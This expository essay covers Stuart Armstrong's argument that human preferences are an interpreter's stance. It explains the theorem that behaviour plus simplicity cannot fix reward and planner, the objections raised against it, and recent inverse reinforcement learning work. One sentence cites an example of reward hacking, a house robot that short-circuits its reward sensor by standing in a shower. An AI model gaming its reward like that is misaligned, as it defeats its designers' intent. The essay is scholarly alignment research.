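# Stuart Armstrong's argument that preferences are an interpretation and not an objective fact

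## The question and the claim

Stuart Armstrong works on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. In August 2019, while at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he published a short post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He argued that a person's preferences are part of an observer's interpretation of what the person does, not an objective fact about the person.

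An everyday example shows the problem Armstrong had in mind. A woman tells her friends that she wants to exercise after work, but most nights she comes home and watches television instead. One friend concludes that she wants to exercise but is too weak-willed to do it. Another concludes that she wants to watch television, pursues that aim very competently, and talks about exercise only because it is something people say. Both friends know the same facts about what she says and does, and both would predict that she will watch television tomorrow.

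Who is right matters little between friends, but it matters a good deal to someone building an AI system to help her. If she wants to exercise, the system might book her a class or suggest a walk before she reaches the sofa. If she wants to watch television, these services are a nuisance and the system should find her better programmes. The builder can't tell from the forecast which of the two systems to make.

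### Splitting behaviour into wants and rationality

Value learning means having an AI system work out what people want from evidence such as their behaviour or statements. One established technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system observes an agent's behaviour and infers the reward the agent is pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the reward and the system learns behaviour that earns it.

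How much this matters depends on what the builder wants the system to do. Much inverse reinforcement learning aims at imitation, as the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* points out, and imitation can at best match human performance. A perfect imitator of the woman would watch television. In the "ambitious" version, the system is meant to learn a function that captures what people care about, and then pursue it more capably than they can. In the discussion below the essay, its author says that to do better than people, a system needs a good model of the mistakes they make.

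Armstrong and Sören Mindermann formalised the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), whose vocabulary recurs throughout the debate. A policy, π, describes what an agent does in every situation. The woman's policy covers what she does tonight, what she would do if a friend were waiting outside in running shoes, and what she says when asked about her plans. A reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each state and represents what the agent wants. A planner, p, is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A planner-reward pair is a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π, so each pair is one way of splitting the same behaviour into wants and rationality.

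A toy version of the woman's life makes this concrete. Suppose there is one situation, an evening at home, and there are two actions. One reward function gives 1 to exercise and 0 to television; another gives 1 to television and 0 to exercise. A rational planner chooses whichever action has the higher reward. A weak-willed planner chooses the sofa regardless. The four combinations produce these evenings:

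| Planner | Reward favours exercise | Reward favours television |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | She exercises | She watches television |
| Weak-willed | She watches television | She watches television |

Her friends see her watching television. This rules out one combination, the rational woman who wants to exercise, and leaves three. Both reward functions are still possible, because each fits the evidence when paired with a suitable planner. The remaining combinations differ in regret, which is how much reward an agent loses by following its policy instead of the best one. If she wants to exercise and is weak-willed, she loses a reward of 1 every evening. If she wants to watch television, she loses nothing, and a system trying to improve her evenings could not increase her reward.

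A learner can avoid the choice by fixing the planner in advance. Economists do this when they use revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose by assuming that they choose rationally. By this method, the woman prefers television. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the method an often acceptable approximation, but they object that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. A weaker assumption is noisy rationality, under which the agent tends to pick better options but makes random mistakes. This does not fit the weak-willed reading either, since random mistakes would not put her on the sofa night after night. According to FHI's plain-language notice of the paper, the difficulty is that people sometimes make systematic mistakes, so a system has to learn their values and biases together.

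Real friends would consider more than one kind of evening. They might notice that she has paid for a class that fines her when she stays away, which would seem odd if she were content to watch television. People do tell such cases apart in this way, and Armstrong and Mindermann grant as much in a footnote about a poker player whose motives are unclear. But they argue that anyone who interprets a person like this is already making many assumptions about human beings. An observer without those assumptions could record that the woman likes paying for classes and likes television, and that she gets both. In the formal setting, the observer has all such evidence at once, since a policy covers every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the ambiguity remains even then, and that a preference for simple explanations does not remove it.

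Asking her does not solve the problem, because her answer is another action that has to be interpreted. A designer could still trust her answer by assuming that people may be mistaken in any of their actions except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. This proposal came up in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*. The essay's author thought it was a better model of human mistakes than most, but noted that it relies on an assumption about people that could be wrong. The commenter who had prompted the proposal agreed, and said they were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go.

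### What a stance is

Armstrong took the word "stance" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used it to mean a strategy for predicting what a thing will do. Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of a chess player who needs to anticipate the moves of a computer opponent.

From the physical stance, an observer predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. An astronomer can calculate where Mars will be next year from its position, its velocity and the masses around it, and supposing that Mars is trying to get there would add nothing. The same method would work on the chess computer in principle, but Dennett thought it would be pointless labour to trace its electrical states through to the printed move. A quicker method, which he called the design stance, is to rely on what the thing was built to do, as people do when they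 expect an alarm clock to ring at the set hour. By 1971 the best chess computers were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way.

Only the intentional stance remained. Armstrong quotes Dennett's description of the method from *True Believers* (1981). The observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Armstrong's example is AlphaZero, a program that plays Go. A person who cannot follow any of its computation can still treat it as trying to win, and so predict how a game against it will end.

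Dennett considered the choice of stance "pragmatic", and "not intrinsically right or wrong". The same person can consistently take the intentional stance towards the computer while playing against it and the physical stance while repairing it. Dennett also pointed out that an observer has to ascribe beliefs and desires together, since each ascription depends on the other. When a prediction fails, people first revise what they thought the agent knew or wanted, and only later doubt its rationality. A friend who expected to meet the woman at the gym would wonder whether she had the wrong day, or needed a rest, before deciding that something was wrong with her will.

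Dennett still thought beliefs were real. In *True Believers* he called belief a perfectly objective phenomenon, but said an observer can discern it only by adopting the intentional stance and confirm it only by checking how well that stance predicts behavior.

Armstrong adds the preference stance, which treats a thing as having preferences that it may pursue irrationally. He concedes that in one sense this is just the intentional stance again. Dennett too divides an agent into what it wants and how well it reasons, and in practice he allows for a good deal of human irrationality. But people take the intentional stance to predict behavior, whereas they take the preference stance, as Armstrong defines it, to find out what someone's preferences are so that they can satisfy them. The woman's friends predict the same evening but would give a helpful machine opposite instructions. If their readings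 predict her equally well, Dennett's check of predictive success gives no reason to call one of them the truth about what she wants.

### The two claims of the post

Armstrong's first claim is that "'Agent A has preferences R' is not a fact about the world." He treats it as a stance about A, or an interpretation of A, that someone chooses to take for some purpose or reason. On this view, the two friends divide the woman's behaviour into wants and rationality differently, and the one who says she wants to exercise has not detected a hidden property that the other missed. The claim is broader than the theorem behind it, which deals only with policies. The woman's brain is also part of the world, and the equation p(R) = π does not describe it. Much of the later disagreement is about whether that omission matters.

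The second claim is psychological. Humans instinctively take a particular preference stance towards one another, and they tend to take much the same one. The stance therefore feels "natural" and intrinsic to the world, but Armstrong thinks that it isn't a feature of the world and that an observer without the instinct need not adopt it. Most people who hear about the woman will probably side with the friend who thinks her weak-willed, and she may well agree with them. People can easily mistake such wide agreement for the discovery of a fact. Dennett had noticed something similar about the intentional stance, which he said people use so habitually and effortlessly that they overlook how much it shapes their expectations of each other.

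The psychological claim does not prove that preferences are an interpretation, because people might share an instinct that tracks something real, as they share a sense of which fruit is ripe. The instinct can explain why, if preferences are an interpretation, hardly anyone experiences them as one. Armstrong's case that they are an interpretation came largely from the theorem.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) published the theorem at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, after releasing a first version of the paper in December 2017. In 2019 Armstrong followed it with a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into a single utility function, which scores how good each possible outcome is for that person. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents the agenda as a kind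 of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions.

Armstrong published the post on stances on 6 August 2019, after the agenda. It grew out of an exchange with a commenter, Veedrac, under another of his posts, *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*. Veedrac doubted that a result about the simplicity of mathematical descriptions carries over to physical people. Armstrong first replied briefly, comparing ascribing a reward function to taking Dennett's intentional stance. He then wrote the new post to clarify the point, and told Veedrac that he had used the comment as a starting point.

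Armstrong does not deny that people want things. "She wants nothing, she just behaves this way" is itself an interpretation of the woman, and is no more objectively true than the others. A commenter on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* insisted that preferring a happy life to one of pure agony is a plain fact about a person. Armstrong's answer was narrower than his title might suggest. He denied that a generic outside observer would describe human beings as having any specific set of preferences in an objective sense. He added that this did not bother him much, because it is sufficient that people have preferences "in a subjective sense", which they can define to some extent through empathy and self-reflection.

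Armstrong also does not hold that all interpretations are equally useful. Someone who takes a stance for a purpose can choose one that serves it badly. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, he says it is to a large extent "perfectly valid" for programmers to rely on their own sense of what people want, since people make very similar assumptions about each other. He asks programmers to recognise that these are assumptions and to watch for cases where their users would make different ones. If the woman, on reflection, regards her evenings in front of the television as failures, a system that reads her as a contented viewer will assist her poorly, even if it predicts every evening correctly.

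## Why behaviour and simplicity do not reveal preferences

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the observer knows a person's whole policy and the environment, meaning which states exist, which actions are available and how each action changes the state. The only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

Suppose a man eats salad for lunch when he is rested and chocolate when he is tired. There are two states and two actions, and his policy is π(rested) = salad and π(tired) = chocolate. Most people would say that he wants salad but fails to choose it when he is tired.

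### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function it is given and always outputs π. The theorem also states that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy. An observer can therefore assign a person any reward function and find a planner that fits the person's behaviour, or choose any planner that can produce the behaviour and find a reward function that fits.

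The same gap appears in probability calculations. To work out how likely the man's behaviour is if he wants salad, an observer must add up its likelihood under every possible planner, weighted by how probable each planner was to begin with. Without those weights, the observer cannot calculate the total. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of Hume's is-ought problem, that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be.

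Five pairs show how much room this leaves. Three of them are degenerate, because an observer can build them mechanically from the policy.

In the indifferent pair, (p_π, 0), the reward is 0 for everything, and p_π outputs π whatever the reward. In the greedy pair, (p_g, R_π), the reward R_π is 1 for whatever the man does in each state and 0 for the alternative. Since p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward, it picks salad when he is rested and chocolate when he is tired.

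The anti-greedy pair is (−p_g, −R_π). The negative of a planner does with a reward what the original planner would do with the opposite reward, so −p(R) = p(−R). The planner −p_g therefore takes the action with the lowest reward. Since −R_π gives −1 to whatever the man does and 0 to the alternative, this pair also produces salad and then chocolate.

The reasonable pair is (p_slip, R_salad). R_salad gives 1 to salad and 0 to chocolate, whether the man is rested or tired. When he is rested, p_slip takes the action with the higher reward, and when he is tired it takes chocolate regardless. The negative of this pair is (−p_slip, −R_salad). −R_salad gives −1 to salad and 0 to chocolate, so it favours chocolate. When he is rested, −p_slip takes the action with the lower reward, which is salad, and when he is tired it takes chocolate regardless. The behaviour is again the same. This holds for any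 pair and its negative, because −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

Suppose the man really wants salad, and an AI chooses two of his lunches, one on a rested day and one on a tired day. Two salads would be worth 2 to him, while the lunches he would choose himself are worth 1.

| Pair | Reading of the man | What the AI serves (rested, tired) | Loss to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Wants nothing | Anything | 0 to 2 |
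| (p_g, R_π) | Wants exactly what he eats | Salad, chocolate | 1 |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Hates whatever he eats and picks it for that reason | Chocolate, salad | 1 |
| (p_slip, R_salad) | Wants salad, slips when tired | Salad, salad | 0 |
| (−p_slip, −R_salad) | Wants chocolate, thwarts himself when rested | Chocolate, chocolate | 2 |

There is a limit to how well an AI can do by playing safe instead of acting on one interpretation. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that see their true reward only through a channel that may distort it. In one example, a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and so receives the maximum reading. They proved that if every distortion is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret that any policy could have.

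The proof pairs each reward function R with its opposite, 1 − R. In the lunch example, when the AI serves x salads over the two lunches, the man loses 2 − x if he wants salad and x if he wants chocolate. These losses add up to 2, so one of them must be at least 1, which is half of the worst possible loss. Tossing a coin for each lunch gives an average loss of 1 whichever he wants, and no strategy guarantees a smaller one.

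Armstrong and Mindermann extended the bound by treating behaviour as a view of the reward distorted by the planner. A reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* thought this step took little work and advised them to emphasise their result about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not choose between the pairs

Armstrong argues that Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, does not rule out the hypothesis that a man hates every lunch he chooses. Such a preference usually solves problems of this kind. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, but a learner that favours smooth curves can still make good predictions.

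Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A short program can turn the simplest pair that fits the man's policy, π, into the indifferent pair. It applies the simplest pair's planner to its reward to get π, wraps π in a planner that ignores its input, and attaches a reward of 0. These steps need the same amount of code however complicated π is, so the indifferent pair's complexity exceeds the simplest pair's by at most a constant, c.

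A similar construction gives the greedy pair, because R_π only checks whether an action is the one that π would take, and p_g only searches for the highest value. Negating both parts of the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy pair, so all three degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum. Negating both parts of any pair (p, R) gives (−p, −R), and negating them again restores the original, so the complexities of a pair and its negative never differ by more than c.

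The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the string "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes a million pages. The result therefore needs a "reasonable" language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one in which none of these conversions lengthens any pair by more than c, where c seems intuitively low. Ordinary programming languages probably qualify, since finding the highest value takes little more than a loop. But researchers don't agree on what makes a language reasonable. The same reviewer also complained that the submitted draft set no upper limit on its constant.

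That complaint matters because small differences in length can greatly change how probable an explanation is. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more probable. Still, which of (p, R) and (−p, −R) is shorter may depend on whether a language expresses "highest" or "lowest" more briefly, which has nothing to do with what the man likes to eat.

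One natural repair is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann considered two measures that add running time, or its logarithm, to program length. The indifferent pair does as well as before, because p_π never uses the reward and takes no longer than π itself. The greedy pair normally runs π once for every available action, but it can avoid this extra running time if the planner can read the reward function's source code. The planner can then detect that the code merely wraps π, and run π once.

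Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could then combine them, for example by treating the man as indifferent when rested and greedy when tired.

These arguments concern particular measures of complexity. Rohin Shah, who republished Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* in a series on value learning, noted that the proof does not clearly extend to every method machine learning uses to favour simple models. He took the proof as suggestive evidence that those methods would fail too.

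### The part that is a conjecture

The argument so far leaves open that the reasonable pair is the simplest one, with the degenerate pairs only slightly more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a reasonable pair is not close to minimal complexity among the pairs that fit a human policy (Conjecture 9). "Reasonable" here means compatible with human judgements about rationality. They could not define it formally, and remarked that a formal definition would probably already solve the problem.

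Their main argument is that a reasonable pair has to contain much more information than a degenerate one. In an experiment on anchoring bias, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to include not only the fact that anchoring exists, but also how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects each individual. From such a pair one can calculate a "bias function", which gives how much the person loses in every state. For the man at lunch this function is very short to describe, 0 when rested and 1 when tired, but for a whole human life it would be enormously long. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, because the loss is always 0 for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and the same at every step for the anti-greedy pair.

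They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, so a reasonable pair includes choices that the policy does not settle. They also say that nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search. The draft treated the complexity of the bias function as a formal assumption. The reviewer at first called this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in their response convincing and raised the paper's score.

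### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that the same argument would rule out finding physical laws. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L acting on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. Degenerate pairs exist here too. The initial conditions could be a void and the law could be that E happens, or the initial conditions could contain all of E and the laws could do nothing. Both pairs are easy to build from E, so they are close to the minimum complexity. The true laws are also complicated, contain information beyond the list of events, and have not yet been fully discovered. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

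Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict what happens, including in experiments nobody has run, and that this corresponds to finding the man's policy. Splitting the policy into wants and rationality is a further step. With unlimited data and computing power, the physicists would be finished, but anyone planning the man's lunches would still have to decide how to split his policy.

Armstrong makes the same point in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* with a joke theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Occam's razor favours general relativity, but a physicist could use the angel theory to make the same predictions. Two readings of the man's preferences also make identical predictions, but acting on one leads to two salads and acting on the other leads to two bars of chocolate.

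Kokotajlo answered that physicists do need the split between laws and initial conditions to ask what would have happened if things had been different. If the laws already contain the whole of history, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, and posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would seem harmless. A commenter who leaned towards Armstrong's view accepted this, but thought that physics probably does run on simple laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions. The commenter would be astonished, however, to learn that people have a reward in their heads that drives what they do.

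Kokotajlo's more damaging point was about Conjecture 9. Suppose the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy π. A description of a degenerate pair has to include π, and the shortest description of π would then be the intended planner applied to the intended reward. The degenerate pairs would therefore be slightly more complex than the intended pair, and a strict search for the simplest pair would find the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved nothing that rules this out. Anchoring shows that the intended pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the conjecture is about which is more complex.

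Armstrong replied that a program for the intended pair can generate both the policy and the bias function, so it must be at least as long as the shortest program that generates both. He compared this to two fully compressed files. One unpacks into a picture and perhaps a small blank image, and the other unpacks into the same picture and a second, elaborate one. The second file must be larger if the elaborate picture is at least partly independent of the shared one.

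Kokotajlo said that this begged the question, since on his hypothesis the policy and the bias function come from the same source and compress together. Armstrong agreed that a simple route from the policy to the bias function might exist, but said that the claim needed support and that the failure to find such a route so far was evidence against it. The discussion ended there. That failure is weak evidence, because people have also failed to write a compact program for human behaviour itself.

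Conjecture 9 matters less for the negative pair, whose complexity is within c of the intended pair's even if Kokotajlo is right. Kokotajlo replied that any theory has a twin in which two reversals cancel out, so if such twins defeated Occam's razor for preferences, they would defeat it everywhere. Armstrong took the razor's success elsewhere as a sign that preferences are different. The example of the angels suggests why he may be right, since choosing the reversed twin does a physicist no harm but costs the man both salads.

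Veedrac, the commenter whose doubts prompted Armstrong to write about stances, argued that a temperature scale can run upwards or downwards with equal simplicity, yet nobody infers that heat is subjective. But people can tell which end of the scale is hot by touching a stove. An observer who knows only the man's policy has no comparable way to tell which lunches are good for him.

Kokotajlo himself did not think simplicity was enough. He expected that better theories of the brain would describe it with many components, not just a planner and a reward, and that people would then have to debate which ones an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

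### What an assumption buys

A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post asked why a few obvious facts could not rule out the wrong rewards, given that simplicity cannot. The commenter had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich and not for self-harm, which seemed enough to rule out any reward that favoured self-harm. Armstrong agreed that ruling out a particular reward is easy and takes at most one bit of information. But he thought that a great many bad rewards simpler than the right one would remain, and that anyone who added enough facts to rule them all out would have written the right reward by hand. The commenter still expected simple constraints to help a lot, and Armstrong asked the commenter to state them explicitly.

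Most research on inverse reinforcement learning starts from a much stronger constraint, the assumption that people maximise expected reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists and machine learning researchers independently arrived at similar methods based on this assumption. These methods can work well in practice. The paper reports that a model fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

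Even with the planner fixed, several rewards can fit the same behaviour, but mathematicians can now describe the leftover ambiguity exactly. A common assumption is that the agent is "soft-optimal", which is a form of noisy rationality. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that then fits a policy:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

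Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor for future rewards, and ν is any function that assigns a number to each state. The ν terms add a bonus for being in a state and subtract it afterwards, so they change the rewards without changing the best behaviour. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this ambiguity remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces, where rewards in situations that the agent never reaches are also undetermined.

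Suppose the man eats salad nine times in ten when rested and chocolate nine times in ten when tired, and that his choice of lunch doesn't affect how tired he is next time. The ν terms in the formula then add the same amount to the reward for each food, so the rewards differ by log 9, or about 2.2, in favour of salad when he is rested and chocolate when he is tired. This is a softened version of R_π. Because the method's assumption rules out systematic mistakes, it treats the chocolate he usually eats when tired as what he prefers.

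Other recent work allows for specific kinds of error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what he likes, such as a viewer trying different genres of film. If an observer assumes only that this person's average loss shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best for him but not how much better it is. If the observer assumes instead that his choices settle into a particular soft-optimal pattern, the observer can recover the reward values approximately. In both cases, the observer supplies a model that limits the mistakes the person can make, and the first model does not fit someone who makes the same mistake all his life.

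Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the requirement that anyone behaves optimally. They use several imperfect demonstrators, set an upper limit on how much each one loses, and keep only the rewards consistent with every limit. In one experiment, 20 demonstrators crossed a grid, each knowing only one of its 20 shortcuts. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error of the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the error of a standard soft-optimal method fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

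Someone has to supply the limits, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. Even known limits may not separate the readings that matter. For example, a limit of 1 on what the man loses over two lunches excludes the anti-greedy reward, under which he loses 2, but allows both R_salad and its negative, because he loses exactly 1 under each.

An observer could also experiment. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs, while the observer sees only the choices. It proves that a user who misperceives payoffs at a fixed rate can behave exactly like an unbiased user facing different odds. Confirmation bias is easier to expose by intervention. If the observer makes a favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up, while a user who discounts bad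 news keeps choosing it. The same test can fail to detect misperception at a fixed rate.

Biechy and colleagues assume that the user wants payoffs and learns by a known rule, so they only need the experiment to identify the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer makes neither assumption. The observer would also learn nothing from running the experiment, because they already know the person's policy, which includes what the person would do in that experiment.

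## Why the human interpretation feels like a fact

Most people who hear about the man's lunches would say at once that he wants salad and gives in when he is tired. Few would come up with five readings. They would also feel that their reading helps them predict him, which is odd if the theorem is right, because every reading that fits his policy predicts the same lunches. Much of Armstrong's post on stances explains that feeling.

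### Empathy as a way of predicting people

An observer can check the intentional stance against what happens next. But the test of a preference stance is whether it yields preferences worth satisfying. The interpretation that the man hates everything he eats fails that test, even though it predicts his lunches perfectly.

Armstrong thinks two preference stances come easily to people. One is to treat someone as a rational agent with a certain goal and expect them to do whatever serves it, as economists often do when they model many people at once. An economist might say that the man values chocolate more when he is tired. The other is to use what Armstrong calls the empathy machine, the evolved human capacity to understand others by modelling them as human. Someone using it can imagine standing at the counter at the end of a bad morning and feel both the pull of the chocolate and the regret.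 People also apply it to things that are not human, and Armstrong thinks they created gods by applying it to the weather. It works quite well for predicting other people.

Armstrong argues that the human interpretation succeeds because the goals that drive people internally, the goals they think they have on reflection, and their expectations of how people with such goals behave all evolved together. He suggests that it was easier for evolution to reuse a person's own goals and sense of rationality to predict others than to create a separate process for prediction. Someone who works out by empathy what the man wants can therefore also predict his behaviour. In Armstrong's view, this is because the observer resembles the man, and it does not make the interpretation any truer of him.

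Armstrong offers no evidence for this history, but most of it isn't necessary for his argument. A person can predict that a swimmer will gasp in cold water by imagining the cold, without knowing anything about nerves. If people predict each other's choices in a similar way, they can predict correctly without having found the only correct way to divide those choices into wants and mistakes.

The same account explains why the human reading seems simple. To someone who already understands angry people, "Thor is angry" is a short explanation of thunder. A full explanation would have to describe a mind capable of anger, which is much more complicated than the laws of electromagnetism. Armstrong argues that "he wants salad but gives in when he is tired" is short for the same reason. An agent without the empathy machine would have to describe the machine too, and would find it simpler to suppose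 that everyone is rational. He imagines a superintelligent AI that has all the world's video feeds and all of social science, and predicts people perfectly. The AI concludes that people are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong."

Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that abilities people find effortless can be extremely hard to program. They compare judging someone's irrationality to social skills, which feel simple but are algorithmically very complex. *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, a short summary of Armstrong's plan for synthesising preferences, extends the point to theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. It argues that because people use this ability subconsciously, it will be very hard to implant in an AI and someone will have to do so deliberately.

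A commenter objected that the same reasoning would apply to recognising cats in pictures, where general learning methods outperform solutions made specially for cats. The reply conceded that such methods might work for theory of mind if trained on the right data, but said that this would not solve the problem of underdefined preferences. Both points seem fair. Moravec's paradox explains why people underestimate how complicated their interpretations are, but it gives little reason to think that a machine could not learn them from examples. However, the examples would themselves be human interpretations, so learning them would not give the machine independent evidence that they were correct.

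### How far people share the interpretation

Armstrong's explanation requires people to interpret each other in much the same way. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, he says that humans are "essentially all the same" compared with random agents making random assumptions about each other. This is a weak standard of similarity, and two friends could easily meet it and still disagree about whether the woman wants to exercise.

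Some of the best evidence that people share a method for inferring preferences comes from an experiment that Jern and colleagues published in 2017. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Participants looked at 47 choices that another person had made between bundles of sweets. The chosen bundle always contained a particular sweet, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked it. For example, choosing that sweet alone over a bundle of two others suggests a stronger liking than choosing it over nothing. The rankings of 43 participants correlated at 0.98 with models that assume a roughly rational chooser and infer the chooser's tastes from the choices. When the items were electric shocks, the correlations for 42 participants were 0.90 and 0.93.

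The participants evidently shared a way of reasoning, but it was closer to the economist's than to the empathy machine's. They assumed that the chooser makes no systematic mistakes, and nothing in the task gave them a reason to suspect any. The woman's friends do have a reason, because they have heard her say that she wants to exercise.

Liu and colleagues also cite a 2006 experiment in which Faro and Rottenstreich compared people's own gambles with their predictions of other people's. Whether people avoided risk or sought it, they predicted that others would do the same, but less strongly. If they had predicted others' choices only by consulting their own goals, their predictions should have matched their own choices. People may predict each other partly through the kind of empathy Armstrong describes, but here they seem to have combined it with an assumption that others are rational.

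There is also evidence that people interpret behaviour differently, some of which Armstrong and Mindermann cite. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours, and attributed the differences to "contrasting cultural conceptions of the person". A textbook figure based on her data, Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, shows that Americans attributed behaviour to personality or attitude, rather than the situation, more often than Hindus in India did. The gap was larger among adults than among children, which suggests that people learn at least part of the difference as they grow up. *Culture and Cause* reports a similar contrast between American and Chinese students in how they perceived the causes of social events, but not of physical ones.

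These findings bear only indirectly on preferences. An American might blame the man's chocolate eating on weak will and an Indian might blame it on his exhausting job, yet both could agree that he wants salad. A disagreement about the Allais paradox is more directly relevant. In a standard version, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and many choose the latter. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the later options are the earlier ones with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each.

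Someone who makes these choices may be making a mistake, or may reasonably place a special value on certainty. In Armstrong's terms, the first reading attributes the odd choices to the planner, and the second attributes them to the reward. When Slovic and Tversky studied the paradox in 1974, they found that people disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing arguments for one of the answers.

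So people agree well about simple choices between sweets but less well about what counts as an error, which a system would need to judge to help the woman. The extent of the agreement is also uncertain, because accounts of everyday psychology draw mainly on data from European Americans, as the psychologist Angeline Lillard pointed out.

### What language models assume about people

Armstrong claims, as a thought experiment, that a non-human observer would regard people as rational. Language models offer something like a test of this claim. Liu and colleagues asked five models to predict how people had chosen between gambles, using 9,831 problems from a large dataset of human decisions. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a 0.94 correlation with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected payoff, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. When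 the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had actually chosen.

A model can also misjudge people by expecting them to think too far ahead. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If all the players reasoned perfectly and expected the others to do the same, they would all pick 0, but people rarely do. Across 16 scenarios copied from earlier experiments, most of the models picked lower numbers than the human players had. A later version of the study tested newer models, which often lost by playing "too smart", according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. They did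 adjust to their opponents, picking numbers near 0 against game theorists and much higher ones against first-year students.

These findings don't quite match what Armstrong predicted. GPT-4o predicted people's choices as if they wanted money and would pursue it efficiently, and Liu and colleagues could show that it was wrong because people chose differently. Armstrong's imaginary AI, however, makes no false forecasts. When someone turns down a good gamble, it can interpret the choice as a preference for certainty and still consider the person rational. An experiment that measures prediction errors cannot test that interpretation.

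Experiments on the models' own choices bear even less directly on the claim, and their results are mixed. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on risky choices. The choices of leading models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1, closely matched those of an agent maximising expected payoff, with correlations from 0.86 to 1, compared with 0.14 for people. But Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found that all 12 of their models, including GPT 5.4, chose premium products more often when the prompt framed the purchase as a pleasure. This framing more than doubled the rate on average, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably removed the effect.

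A more basic difficulty is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of people interpreting one another. On the sweets task, GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with the human participants'. It could have learned from its training text how humans infer tastes, so it cannot stand in for an observer who has never encountered that way of thinking. The result is better evidence against a strong reading of Moravec's paradox, since nobody had to write out the rules for judging who likes which sweet.

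### Veedrac's objection

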